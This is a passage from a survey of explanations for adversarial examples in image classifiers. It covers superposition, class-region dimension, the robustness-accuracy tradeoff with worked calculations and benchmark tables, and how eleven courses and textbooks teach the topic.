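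Training can also lead to a fragile solution when a robust one is available. Vardi and colleagues argued this for two-layer networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-robust Networks* (2022). The theorem that Kumano and colleagues borrowed from Frei and colleagues allows a short calculation of the same kind.

Suppose there are 100 training images in 10,000 dimensions, each of norm 100 and all at right angles to one another, and the λs are equal. The trained network's boundary is then perpendicular to the sum of the yx terms, a vector of norm 100 × √100 = 1,000. The dot product of a training image with this vector has magnitude 100² = 10,000, so each training image is 10,000/1,000 = 10 away from the boundary, while any two training images are 100 × √2 ≈ 141 apart.

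A network with one hidden unit per training image can do much better. Let each unit switch on only when the dot product of its image with the input exceeds 5,000, and then vote for that image's label. A perturbation of norm less than 50 changes each dot product by less than 5,000. The correct unit therefore stays on and the others stay off, so the network tolerates perturbations five times as large. (The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the networks in the borrowed theorem have no such thresholds.)

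Gradient training misses the robust solution because it lets every training image contribute to every decision. In general the distance to the boundary is √(d/N), where N is the number of training images. In this setting, that distance therefore shrinks as N grows, while the robust network's tolerance stays the same.

This supplies a mechanism for the linearity hypothesis, since the network could represent a more robust, nonlinear function but learns one with a flat boundary. It is also evidence that fragile patterns are not the only cause, because the calculation works even if the labels are random. However, the theorem's assumptions are far from realistic for photographs. It requires every pair of images to be nearly at right angles, with a dot product less than 1/(3N) of their squared norm, which is impossible for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

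Two papers from 2020 also attribute adversarial examples to the training procedure. *Feature Purification* proves that, for a particular artificial dataset, gradient descent on clean data gives a two-layer network non-robust features, which adversarial training can then make robust. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues found wrongly labelled images in MNIST and CIFAR. Ordinary networks memorise the wrong labels, while adversarially trained ones fail to learn some of them. Nakkiran had demonstrated that memorising wrong labels can cause adversarial examples, but only with black and white squares, and this paper extends the finding to real datasets. However, removing the wrong labels did not make the networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues add that ordinary training favours simple boundaries, which may be less robust than complex ones.

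### Superposition

Another account concerns how a trained network stores features. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of the units' values, with directions that are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most images, so features with overlapping directions seldom appear together.

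Suppose that a layer with two units stores three features, fur, wheels and wings, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off the fur, the network takes the first coordinate, which equals

fur − 0.5 × wheels − 0.5 × wings.

A cat with fur of strength 1 and no wheels or wings gives a reading of 1. A car with only wheels gives −0.5, which a rectifier turns into the correct answer of 0.

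Suppose an attacker can change the three strengths of the cat picture by a total L2 norm of 0.6. If the features did not interfere, the best attack would be to lower the fur by 0.6, leaving a reading of 0.4. With interference, the attacker can lower the fur by 0.49 and raise wheels and wings by 0.245 each, which lowers the reading by 0.735, to 0.265. As in the dot-product argument, many small contributions add up. In general, when k features of equal strength are spread evenly over m dimensions, interference multiplies the attacker's effect by √(k/m), which is 1.22 here and 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

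Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this interference might explain adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence for this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

Superposition could explain several known facts about adversarial examples. Perturbations would look like noise because the features they activate have nothing in common with the target except a shared direction. Training on mislabelled images would work because the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful. These explanations are unproven sketches. Explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks also requires assuming that separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways, since otherwise different features would interfere in each.

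Gorton and Lewis's second line of evidence came from a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. They trained 30 copies on data in which each feature was present with a probability ranging from 1 down to 0.1. Rarer features lead to more superposition, which they measured as the number of features per dimension. They estimated this by summing the squared weights, to which each stored feature contributes about 1, and dividing by the number of dimensions. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input norm. It did more damage as superposition increased, except that vulnerability dipped markedly when the network stored features in opposite pairs.

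Changing how often features occur also changes the data being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the measured effect too small, because an attacker has less to exploit when fewer features are active. Their third experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the same kind of data and training the toy networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. The number of features per dimension fell. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

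The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a real image classifier trained on ImageNet. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on its layers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs a layer's values from the few that are active. More superposition should make reconstruction harder. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on networks with stronger adversarial training.

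Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause for this other than reduced superposition, but the theory of non-robust features suggests another. If adversarial training makes a network ignore thousands of fragile patterns, it has fewer features left to reconstruct, whether or not those features interfere with each other.

They also counted active features in 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD examples activated 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features at once. But FGSM examples activated only 128, and FGSM fools ordinary networks much of the time, so an attack does not seem to need many more active features to succeed.

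No one has yet changed the amount of superposition in a real network and measured the effect on its robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. Their explanation is largely compatible with the MIT paper's, although their title echoes that paper's title. The MIT paper is about which patterns the data contain, while Gorton and Lewis are concerned with how a network stores them. Superposition is most closely related to the linearity explanation, because interference gives a reason why a network responds so steeply to small changes. Gorton and Lewis write that if superposition is the main cause, a robust network must give up some of its capacity.

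### The dimension of class regions

In the most recent of these accounts, Salvatore and colleagues (2026) define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They propose that adversarial examples exist because this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it.

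To sample the region for "cat", they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that it shows a cat. After collecting many samples, they compute the variances λ₁ to λ_D along the main directions in which the samples vary, where D is the number of pixel values. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

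If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If four directions have variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction has most of the variance. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. An ordinary ImageNet network gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, gave a similar result. Its regions had more than 135,000 dimensions, and a prompt of random letters gave about as many as "a photo of a bedroom".

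Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension of the class regions fell as robust accuracy rose. In one network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the dimensions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The most robust networks averaged about 250, which is still about 25 times the figure for photographs. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse regions had dimensions of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from these regions looked recognisably like those animals, while samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

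A simple model explains why dimension should affect distance. Suppose that the region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term is the distance in directions where the ellipsoid has no extent. For D = 3,072, it is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In simulations, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. That is a distance of about 7, still several times the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8 levels out of 255, which is 1.7. The model gets the trend right but does not account for how close real adversarial examples are.

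The 18 networks showed the same trend. The squared distance that the search had to travel from noise was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. But the sampling method itself produces part of this correlation. If a network is so fragile that a tiny step makes it confident, each sample is almost identical to the noise it started from, and noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio would then be high because the network is fragile, so it could not count as independent evidence of what causes the fragility.

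The comparison with photographs is also uneven. A network's confidence changes continuously, so any image that it confidently classifies as a cat is surrounded by a small ball of images that it also classifies as cats. Strictly speaking, the region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The same is true of human perception, because people still see a cat after a little random noise is added to the picture. A fair comparison would compare the network's region with all the images that people accept as cats, and the photographs in a dataset are only a small part of those. The participation ratio is still informative, because it indicates in how many directions a region is wide, and people seem very unlikely to accept most of the noise images as cats.

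Salvatore and colleagues present their account as a rival to the theory of non-robust features. They argue that a robust network does more than ignore particular patterns, since its whole class region shrinks. But a network that ignored many fragile patterns would no longer be confident about noise images that happen to contain them, which would also shrink its class regions. Their account differs more clearly from the geometric accounts, which placed the cause in the dimension of the input space or of the data. A designer cannot change either of these, whereas the dimension of a class region depends on training. None of the 18 networks was trained explicitly to lower that dimension, and training a network to do so would be the most direct test of whether the dimension causes the vulnerability.

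## Whether robustness must cost accuracy, 2018 to 2026

Networks that resist adversarial examples usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. The robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 lost about eight percentage points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, and researchers have argued ever since about whether such a loss is avoidable. The tradeoff may apply to every possible classifier for a task, including those nobody knows how to train, or only to the networks that today's methods and datasets produce, in which case better methods could remove it.

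### A task on which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some tasks have a tradeoff in principle, a theorem Mądry cited in the 2018 tutorial. In their example, the two classes are equally common, with labels y of +1 and −1, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are independent and normally distributed with a small mean ηy and a variance of 1.

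Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each of the 10,000 weak features. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and a classifier that uses its sign is right 0.1% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ stays 95% accurate under attack.

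No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. The theorem states that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

when the budget is 2η or more. (Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation.) For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy thus has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ attains.

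In the proof, the attacker shifts the weak features by 2η, which gives them exactly the distribution of the other class. An attacked input whose x₁ is correct then looks just like an ordinary input of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the data is wrong on at most a fifth of them. The correct answer for the matching attacked inputs is the opposite class, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right. They make up 95% of all attacked inputs and therefore contribute at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 to accuracy under attack. Errors on any other ordinary inputs would add almost nothing to that accuracy.

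The argument does not depend on the number of training examples, so the tradeoff would remain with unlimited data. Its size depends on p. Full robustness lowers accuracy by about five percentage points in the example, and would not lower it at all if x₁ were always right, as in the similar task that Ilyas and colleagues later described. The theorem does not establish how reliable the robust patterns in photographs are.

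The task also differs from photographs in that the attack makes the numbers fit the other class far better than the original one. An observer who saw only the altered input would therefore do well to choose the "wrong" label, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog.

Human vision seems to be both accurate and robust, which would rule out an inherent tradeoff for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If that is right, human vision shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that one can match the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

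Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theorem's general picture. The ordinary network had 92.20% standard accuracy. Adversarial training lowered it further with every increase in the L∞ budget:

| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget | Ordinary network's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

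Using unaltered images for half of each training batch at the largest budget raised standard accuracy to 84.72% and lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. With the network and the data fixed, gains on one measure came with losses on the other.

On MNIST, by contrast, adversarial training with a small L2 budget of 0.5 raised standard accuracy slightly, from 99.31% to 99.41%. The 2014 experiments had found a similar gain with FGSM. Adversarial training also helped when there were few training images, but this advantage shrank as the researchers added more, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate than those trained normally.

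### The cost in training data

Robustness may instead require more examples than the usual datasets contain. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues analysed a task in which the inputs of class y follow a normal distribution around yθ. The vector θ has d coordinates of typical size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d.

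Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, and σ is 5. A linear classifier can learn from a single example by using that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On new inputs, its output in favour of the correct class has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its standard accuracy is above 99.9%.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25, the dot-product argument shows that the output can fall by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. When the weights come from one example, they are mostly noise, and the sum is about 40,700. The attack then lowers the output by about 10,200, which is more than its mean, and the classifier is right only about half the time. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise. The attack then lowers the output by only about 3,800, and the classifier is still almost always right.

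Schmidt and colleagues showed that, in general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. They also proved that with fewer examples than this, apart from a logarithmic factor, every learning method has an expected robust accuracy of about 50% at best, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Robustness on this task requires more examples, but with enough of them a single classifier can be both accurate and robust. On the task of Tsipras and colleagues, extra examples do not remove the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

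A second task, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, helps explain why MNIST is unusual. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier can first apply a threshold at zero, rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1. This undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding such a threshold to a network gave almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Kolter and Mądry were therefore right not to expect their MNIST results to hold for other images.

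On CIFAR-10 test images, an adversarially trained network had 87% standard accuracy and 47% robust accuracy, the best published robust accuracy at the time. Its robust accuracy on training images was about 50 points higher, so the network could fit the attacked training images but failed to generalise from them. This explains the low robust accuracy, but not why standard accuracy also falls.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an artificial example in which a lack of data also causes the fall in accuracy. Ordinary training needs only a few labelled points along a line to find a simple function that fits the rest. Robust training must also fit the perturbed points, and it produces a staircase-shaped function that generalises poorly unless the training points cover the whole line. The gap between the two methods' error on unperturbed inputs shrank as the training set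 grew. With training points along the entire line, the robust function would have had the lower error.

The extra points do not need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model trained on the labelled data labels a large supply of unlabelled data, and a second model then trains robustly on both. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this removes the tradeoff in linear regression, where the model reaches the best possible robust error without any increase in standard error. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled pictures from a larger collection, robust self-training lowered both standard and robust error compared with adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images. Ordinary training is a harder comparison, and the paper does not prove that robust self-training can match its accuracy on photographs.

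These findings seem to conflict with those of Tsipras and colleagues, whose robust networks became less accurate than standard ones as the training set grew. Both could be correct if the gap first widens and then narrows as training data increases. Tsipras and colleagues had at most the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and robustness may require far more. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. It measures robustness with networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, so a wide enough margin guarantees resistance to every perturbation within the allowed size.

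### How far apart the classes lie

If images of different classes were closer together than the attacker could move them, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images were this close in four datasets by measuring the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

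| Dataset | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Two images can be perturbed into the same image only if they are at most twice the perturbation budget apart. For CIFAR-10, that limit is 16 levels out of 255, and the closest pair is 54 levels apart.

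Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 levels from every other. A perturbation of 8 levels can change each distance by at most 8. The altered image is within 8 levels of its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the classifier still chooses the correct class.

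They conclude that the tradeoff "is not inherent" to image classification, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. The classifier in their proof needs every possible image in each class, including those nobody has photographed. With only a training set, the training image nearest to a new cat photo may show a dog. The researchers acknowledge that distances within a dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images, but add that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets.

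A sample can also look well separated even when the underlying task has a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues with d = 10,000. Any two inputs differ by random noise in every coordinate, so the L∞ distance between them is the largest of 10,000 random differences. The closest pair from opposite classes would be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. Yet by the theorem, no classifier for this task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues are right that the full distribution is not separated, because normal distributions are unbounded, but we could not see this from the sample. We therefore cannot tell from the distances in the table whether photographs resemble that task.

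Their training experiments give better evidence that current methods cause part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of the unaltered training images but only 83.51% of the test images. An ordinarily trained network classified 93.81% of the test images correctly. To improve generalisation, the researchers combined dropout, which switches off units at random during training, with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output when the input changes slightly. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%.

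Standard and robust accuracy could rise together only because the first network had not reached any theoretical limit. An ordinary network with dropout still reached 96.66% standard accuracy, so part of the accuracy loss remained.

### The measured loss

The best figures have improved greatly since then. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models, a comparison most papers on robustness leave out. The last column in the table gives the average loss of accuracy relative to an ordinary network of the same design, where that network's accuracy has been published. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

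| Task and budget | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

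In 2018, the best CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues could report had 87% standard accuracy and 47% robust accuracy. Both figures have since risen, with robust accuracy up almost 30 points. Much of the early loss in standard accuracy therefore came from the training methods and data of the time. If robustness had required that loss, such a large gain in robust accuracy would have lowered standard accuracy further.

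In 2018, Goodfellow proposed a rule for choosing between models. Under this rule, if an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues was the better choice only when more than about 15% of inputs were attacks. For today's most robust model, compared with the best ordinary one, the threshold is about 7%.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest standard accuracy among the robust CIFAR-10 models for the L∞ budget, at 95.23%. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The best ordinary model improved less, from 87.54% to 91.00%, so the gap narrowed from 25 points to under 14.

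Only two robust models were more accurate than the ordinary network Bunzel matched them with, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. Bunzel compared the first, a CIFAR-10 model with the L2 budget, to a network with a related but not identical design. The second was an ImageNet model, and for many ImageNet designs Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe, although better recipes now exist. Neither result therefore shows that robustness came without a loss of accuracy.

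Some of the matched baselines are unreliable. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model loses 20.21 points of accuracy, which implies a baseline of 95.34% for ordinary training. He uses the same figure for the same substitute design on CIFAR-10, and it is far above the 80.75% he gives for a similar network on CIFAR-100. The table therefore leaves out all substitute designs.

Researchers also disagree about which CIFAR-10 model is the most robust. Bunzel's 75.28% is accuracy under AutoAttack alone. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what current methods could achieve.

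### Scale, synthetic data and invalid test images

That other network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used image generators to produce 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Their largest network reached 93.68% standard accuracy along with its 73.71% robust accuracy. Another, trained only on synthetic pictures, reached 93.27% and 71.7%.

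To predict how much further this approach could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic data, the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks reduce the first term and more data reduces the second, but E remains. The loss here combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues converted it into a predicted ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends far beyond the data.

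Bartoldson and colleagues also asked why a ceiling should exist. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, labelled the altered versions of these images. The people were on average 25 points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming that people would recognise every altered image that the network got right, the team estimated human accuracy on the full set of altered images at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

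They judged 727 of the altered images invalid because too few labellers recognised the original class. For 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on a robust network can evidently turn a blurry 32 × 32 picture of a horse into a passable picture of something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The study is small, and its labellers knew what the research was about. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how accurate people would be against an attack on human vision. But the invalid images show a further weakness in the argument from separation. The closest photographs of different classes in CIFAR-10 are 54 levels apart, yet changes of at most 8 levels changed what people saw. Images that people would place in different classes can therefore be much closer together than the dataset's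 photographs of different classes are.

This ceiling applies to robust accuracy and need not affect standard accuracy. A classifier could answer "horse" for every image within 8 levels of a horse photograph and still make no mistakes on ordinary pictures, as long as no real photograph of a deer is that close. It would disagree with people about some altered images, but the benchmark scores those answers as correct.

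Robustness within one L∞ budget is also a narrow test, as Gilmer and Hendrycks argued in 2019. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which changing hue and saturation reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

### What each account predicts

Each explanation of adversarial examples implies something different about what robustness requires. Goodfellow and colleagues stated what linearity implies in 2014, Gilmer and colleagues did so for geometry, and Gorton and Lewis did so for superposition. The entry for bugs follows from a remark by Engstrom and colleagues that better training might remove adversarial examples if they were only flaws in the model.

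| Account | What robustness should cost | What the measurements show |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Ease of training, with no necessary loss of accuracy | Robust training is expensive, but the robust networks are more linear |
| High-dimensional geometry | No accuracy, since robustness should improve as test error falls | Equally accurate networks differ greatly in robustness |
| Non-robust features | Accuracy, wherever fragile patterns carry information that robust ones lack | A loss in almost every comparison |
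| Bugs | No accuracy, once training removes the flaws | Better training can raise both accuracies, but a loss remains |
| Superposition | Capacity, so larger networks should lose less | Larger networks help, but mainly together with more data |

The geometric prediction fits the evidence worst, because low test error is not enough to make a network robust. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.81% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the most robust model in Bunzel's survey had almost the same standard accuracy, 93.60%, and 75.28% robust accuracy.

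*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted formula, the L∞ perturbation needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third of that for a model with 60%. The formula gives a perturbation of zero at 86% accuracy, which later models have passed, so the trend cannot continue in that form. The models also have different designs, which may differ in robustness for reasons other than accuracy.

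Goodfellow and his co-authors were right that robust networks would be harder to train. With the usual ten-step attack, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. But they expected the difficulty to come from making networks less linear, and adversarial training makes them more linear.

The evidence on capacity is mixed for the superposition explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the previous record holder to train a smaller network on more data. Their network, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for the older network, with 267 million. So a lack of capacity did not limit the older network. Under their formulas, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, so capacity still matters at larger scales.

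The features account fits the pattern of losses best. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points at a budget of 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255. A larger budget makes more patterns fragile, so a robust network can use less information. The average loss is also larger with 100 classes than with ten, as expected if faint patterns help most with fine distinctions. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks also have lower confidence, typically 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

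A shortage of data would produce much the same pattern. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and in the analysis of Schmidt and colleagues, a larger budget requires more training examples. If robust networks lose accuracy because they lack examples, the loss should eventually disappear as the training set grows, but if they lose accuracy because they give up useful information, some loss should remain however much data they have.

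The loss of accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network is 1.7 points less accurate on ordinary images than an ordinary network of a smaller, related design, which scores 95.34%. However, only the robust network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, so the comparison probably understates the loss. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary network of the same design trained on the same images. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the largest designs on RobustBench, and lists training ordinary versions of them as future work.

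## What courses and textbooks have taught since 2019

Linearity is still the most common explanation, named in five of eleven lectures, tutorials and textbook chapters from 2018 to 2025. Only two mention the theory that models use real but fragile patterns, three name no cause, and none explains concentration of measure or superposition. Several of the slide decks contain evidence against the explanation the teacher favours, but no teacher presents it as such.

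### Eleven sets of materials

The eleven sources were chosen for variety, not at random. All are in English and free online, and they come from nine universities, one textbook and one programming library. They include no complete AI-safety course and nothing from 2026, so the counts don't describe teaching in general. Most of the university sources are single lectures from longer courses, so a topic missing from one may have come up in another lecture.

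Six date from 2019 to 2021:

- *Adversarial Training* (Arulraj, 2019), from a data-analytics course at Georgia Tech
- *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness of DNNs* (Paschali, 2019), from a medical-imaging course at TU Munich
- *Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020), from a general machine-learning course at Purdue
- *Adversarial examples and human-ML alignment* (Santurkar and Tsipras, 2020), a set of programming exercises for a tutorial at MIT
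- Levine's *Adversarial Examples*, a Berkeley lecture from spring 2021
- Hamm and Mehra's *Adversarial Attacks*, a 2021 tutorial at Tulane

The other five are newer or still in use:

- *Adversarial Robustness* (University of Pennsylvania, 2024), from CIS 7000, a course on trustworthy machine learning
- *Robustness* (Yu, 2025), from an introductory course at Waterloo
- *CSCI 699* (Sharan, 2025), the first two lectures of a course at the University of Southern California (USC)
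- Molnar's *Adversarial Examples*, an undated chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning
- *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a coding tutorial on the website of the PyTorch library, last updated in January 2025

| Material | Cause named | How firmly | Evidence against it | Accuracy of robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arulraj, 2019 | Overfitting, then piecewise linearity | Slide titles without qualification | None | A benefit only: adversarial training "provides regularization" |
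| Paschali, 2019 | Linearity | "This suggests" | None | "Usually classification accuracy is lower" |
| Chan, 2020 | None | – | – | Not covered |
| Santurkar and Tsipras, 2020 | "well-generalizing features" | As the conclusion of an experiment | None | Not covered in the exercise on causes |
| Levine, 2021 | Linearity, with fragile patterns as another way to put it | "There is reason to believe" | None against linearity, three points against overfitting | "Usually doesn't come for free" |
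| Hamm and Mehra, 2021 | Ordinary errors: a "generalization issue" | "Other views exist too" | Not presented as such | "There is an accuracy-robustness tradeoff" |
| University of Pennsylvania, 2024 | None | – | – | Not covered |
| Yu, 2025 | The model is "not sufficiently smooth" | "Intuitively" | None | Not covered |
| Sharan, 2025 | "Linearity as a source of brittleness" | "a source", which leaves room for others | Not presented as such | "Natural accuracy degrades when using adversarial training" |
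| Molnar, undated | Linearity | As fact: "This vulnerability occurs when" | Not presented as such | Not covered |
| Inkawhich, updated 2025 | None | – | – | Not covered |

### Counter-evidence in the slides

Sharan introduced linearity as a "detour" before deriving FGSM, and cited only the 2014 paper for it. Later in the same lecture, Sharan showed these CIFAR-10 accuracies from Mądry and colleagues:

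| Training | No attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 29 percentage points more than FGSM does, but for the network trained on PGD examples the difference is only 10 points. PGD's extra steps help an attacker little when the loss is nearly linear, so the robust network appears to be the more linear of the two, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Qin and colleagues had found.

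The network trained on FGSM examples is odder, because it is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Sharan returned to this a week later, in a list of things the students had noticed, and called it "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on such examples can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. The students had also noticed that PGD is the stronger attack, but the slides don't connect either observation with linearity.

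That second lecture ends with a section on backdoors, headed "Understanding adversarial examples". A company that trains a loan classifier for a bank could build in a hidden flaw, so that a tiny change to an applicant's data always gets the loan approved. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who can only query the classifier has no feasible way to find an input on which it differs from a clean one. So a model can be vulnerable without its test accuracy showing it. But somebody has to plant this flaw, and the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks. The heading includes the words "Part 1", so later lectures may have covered other explanations.

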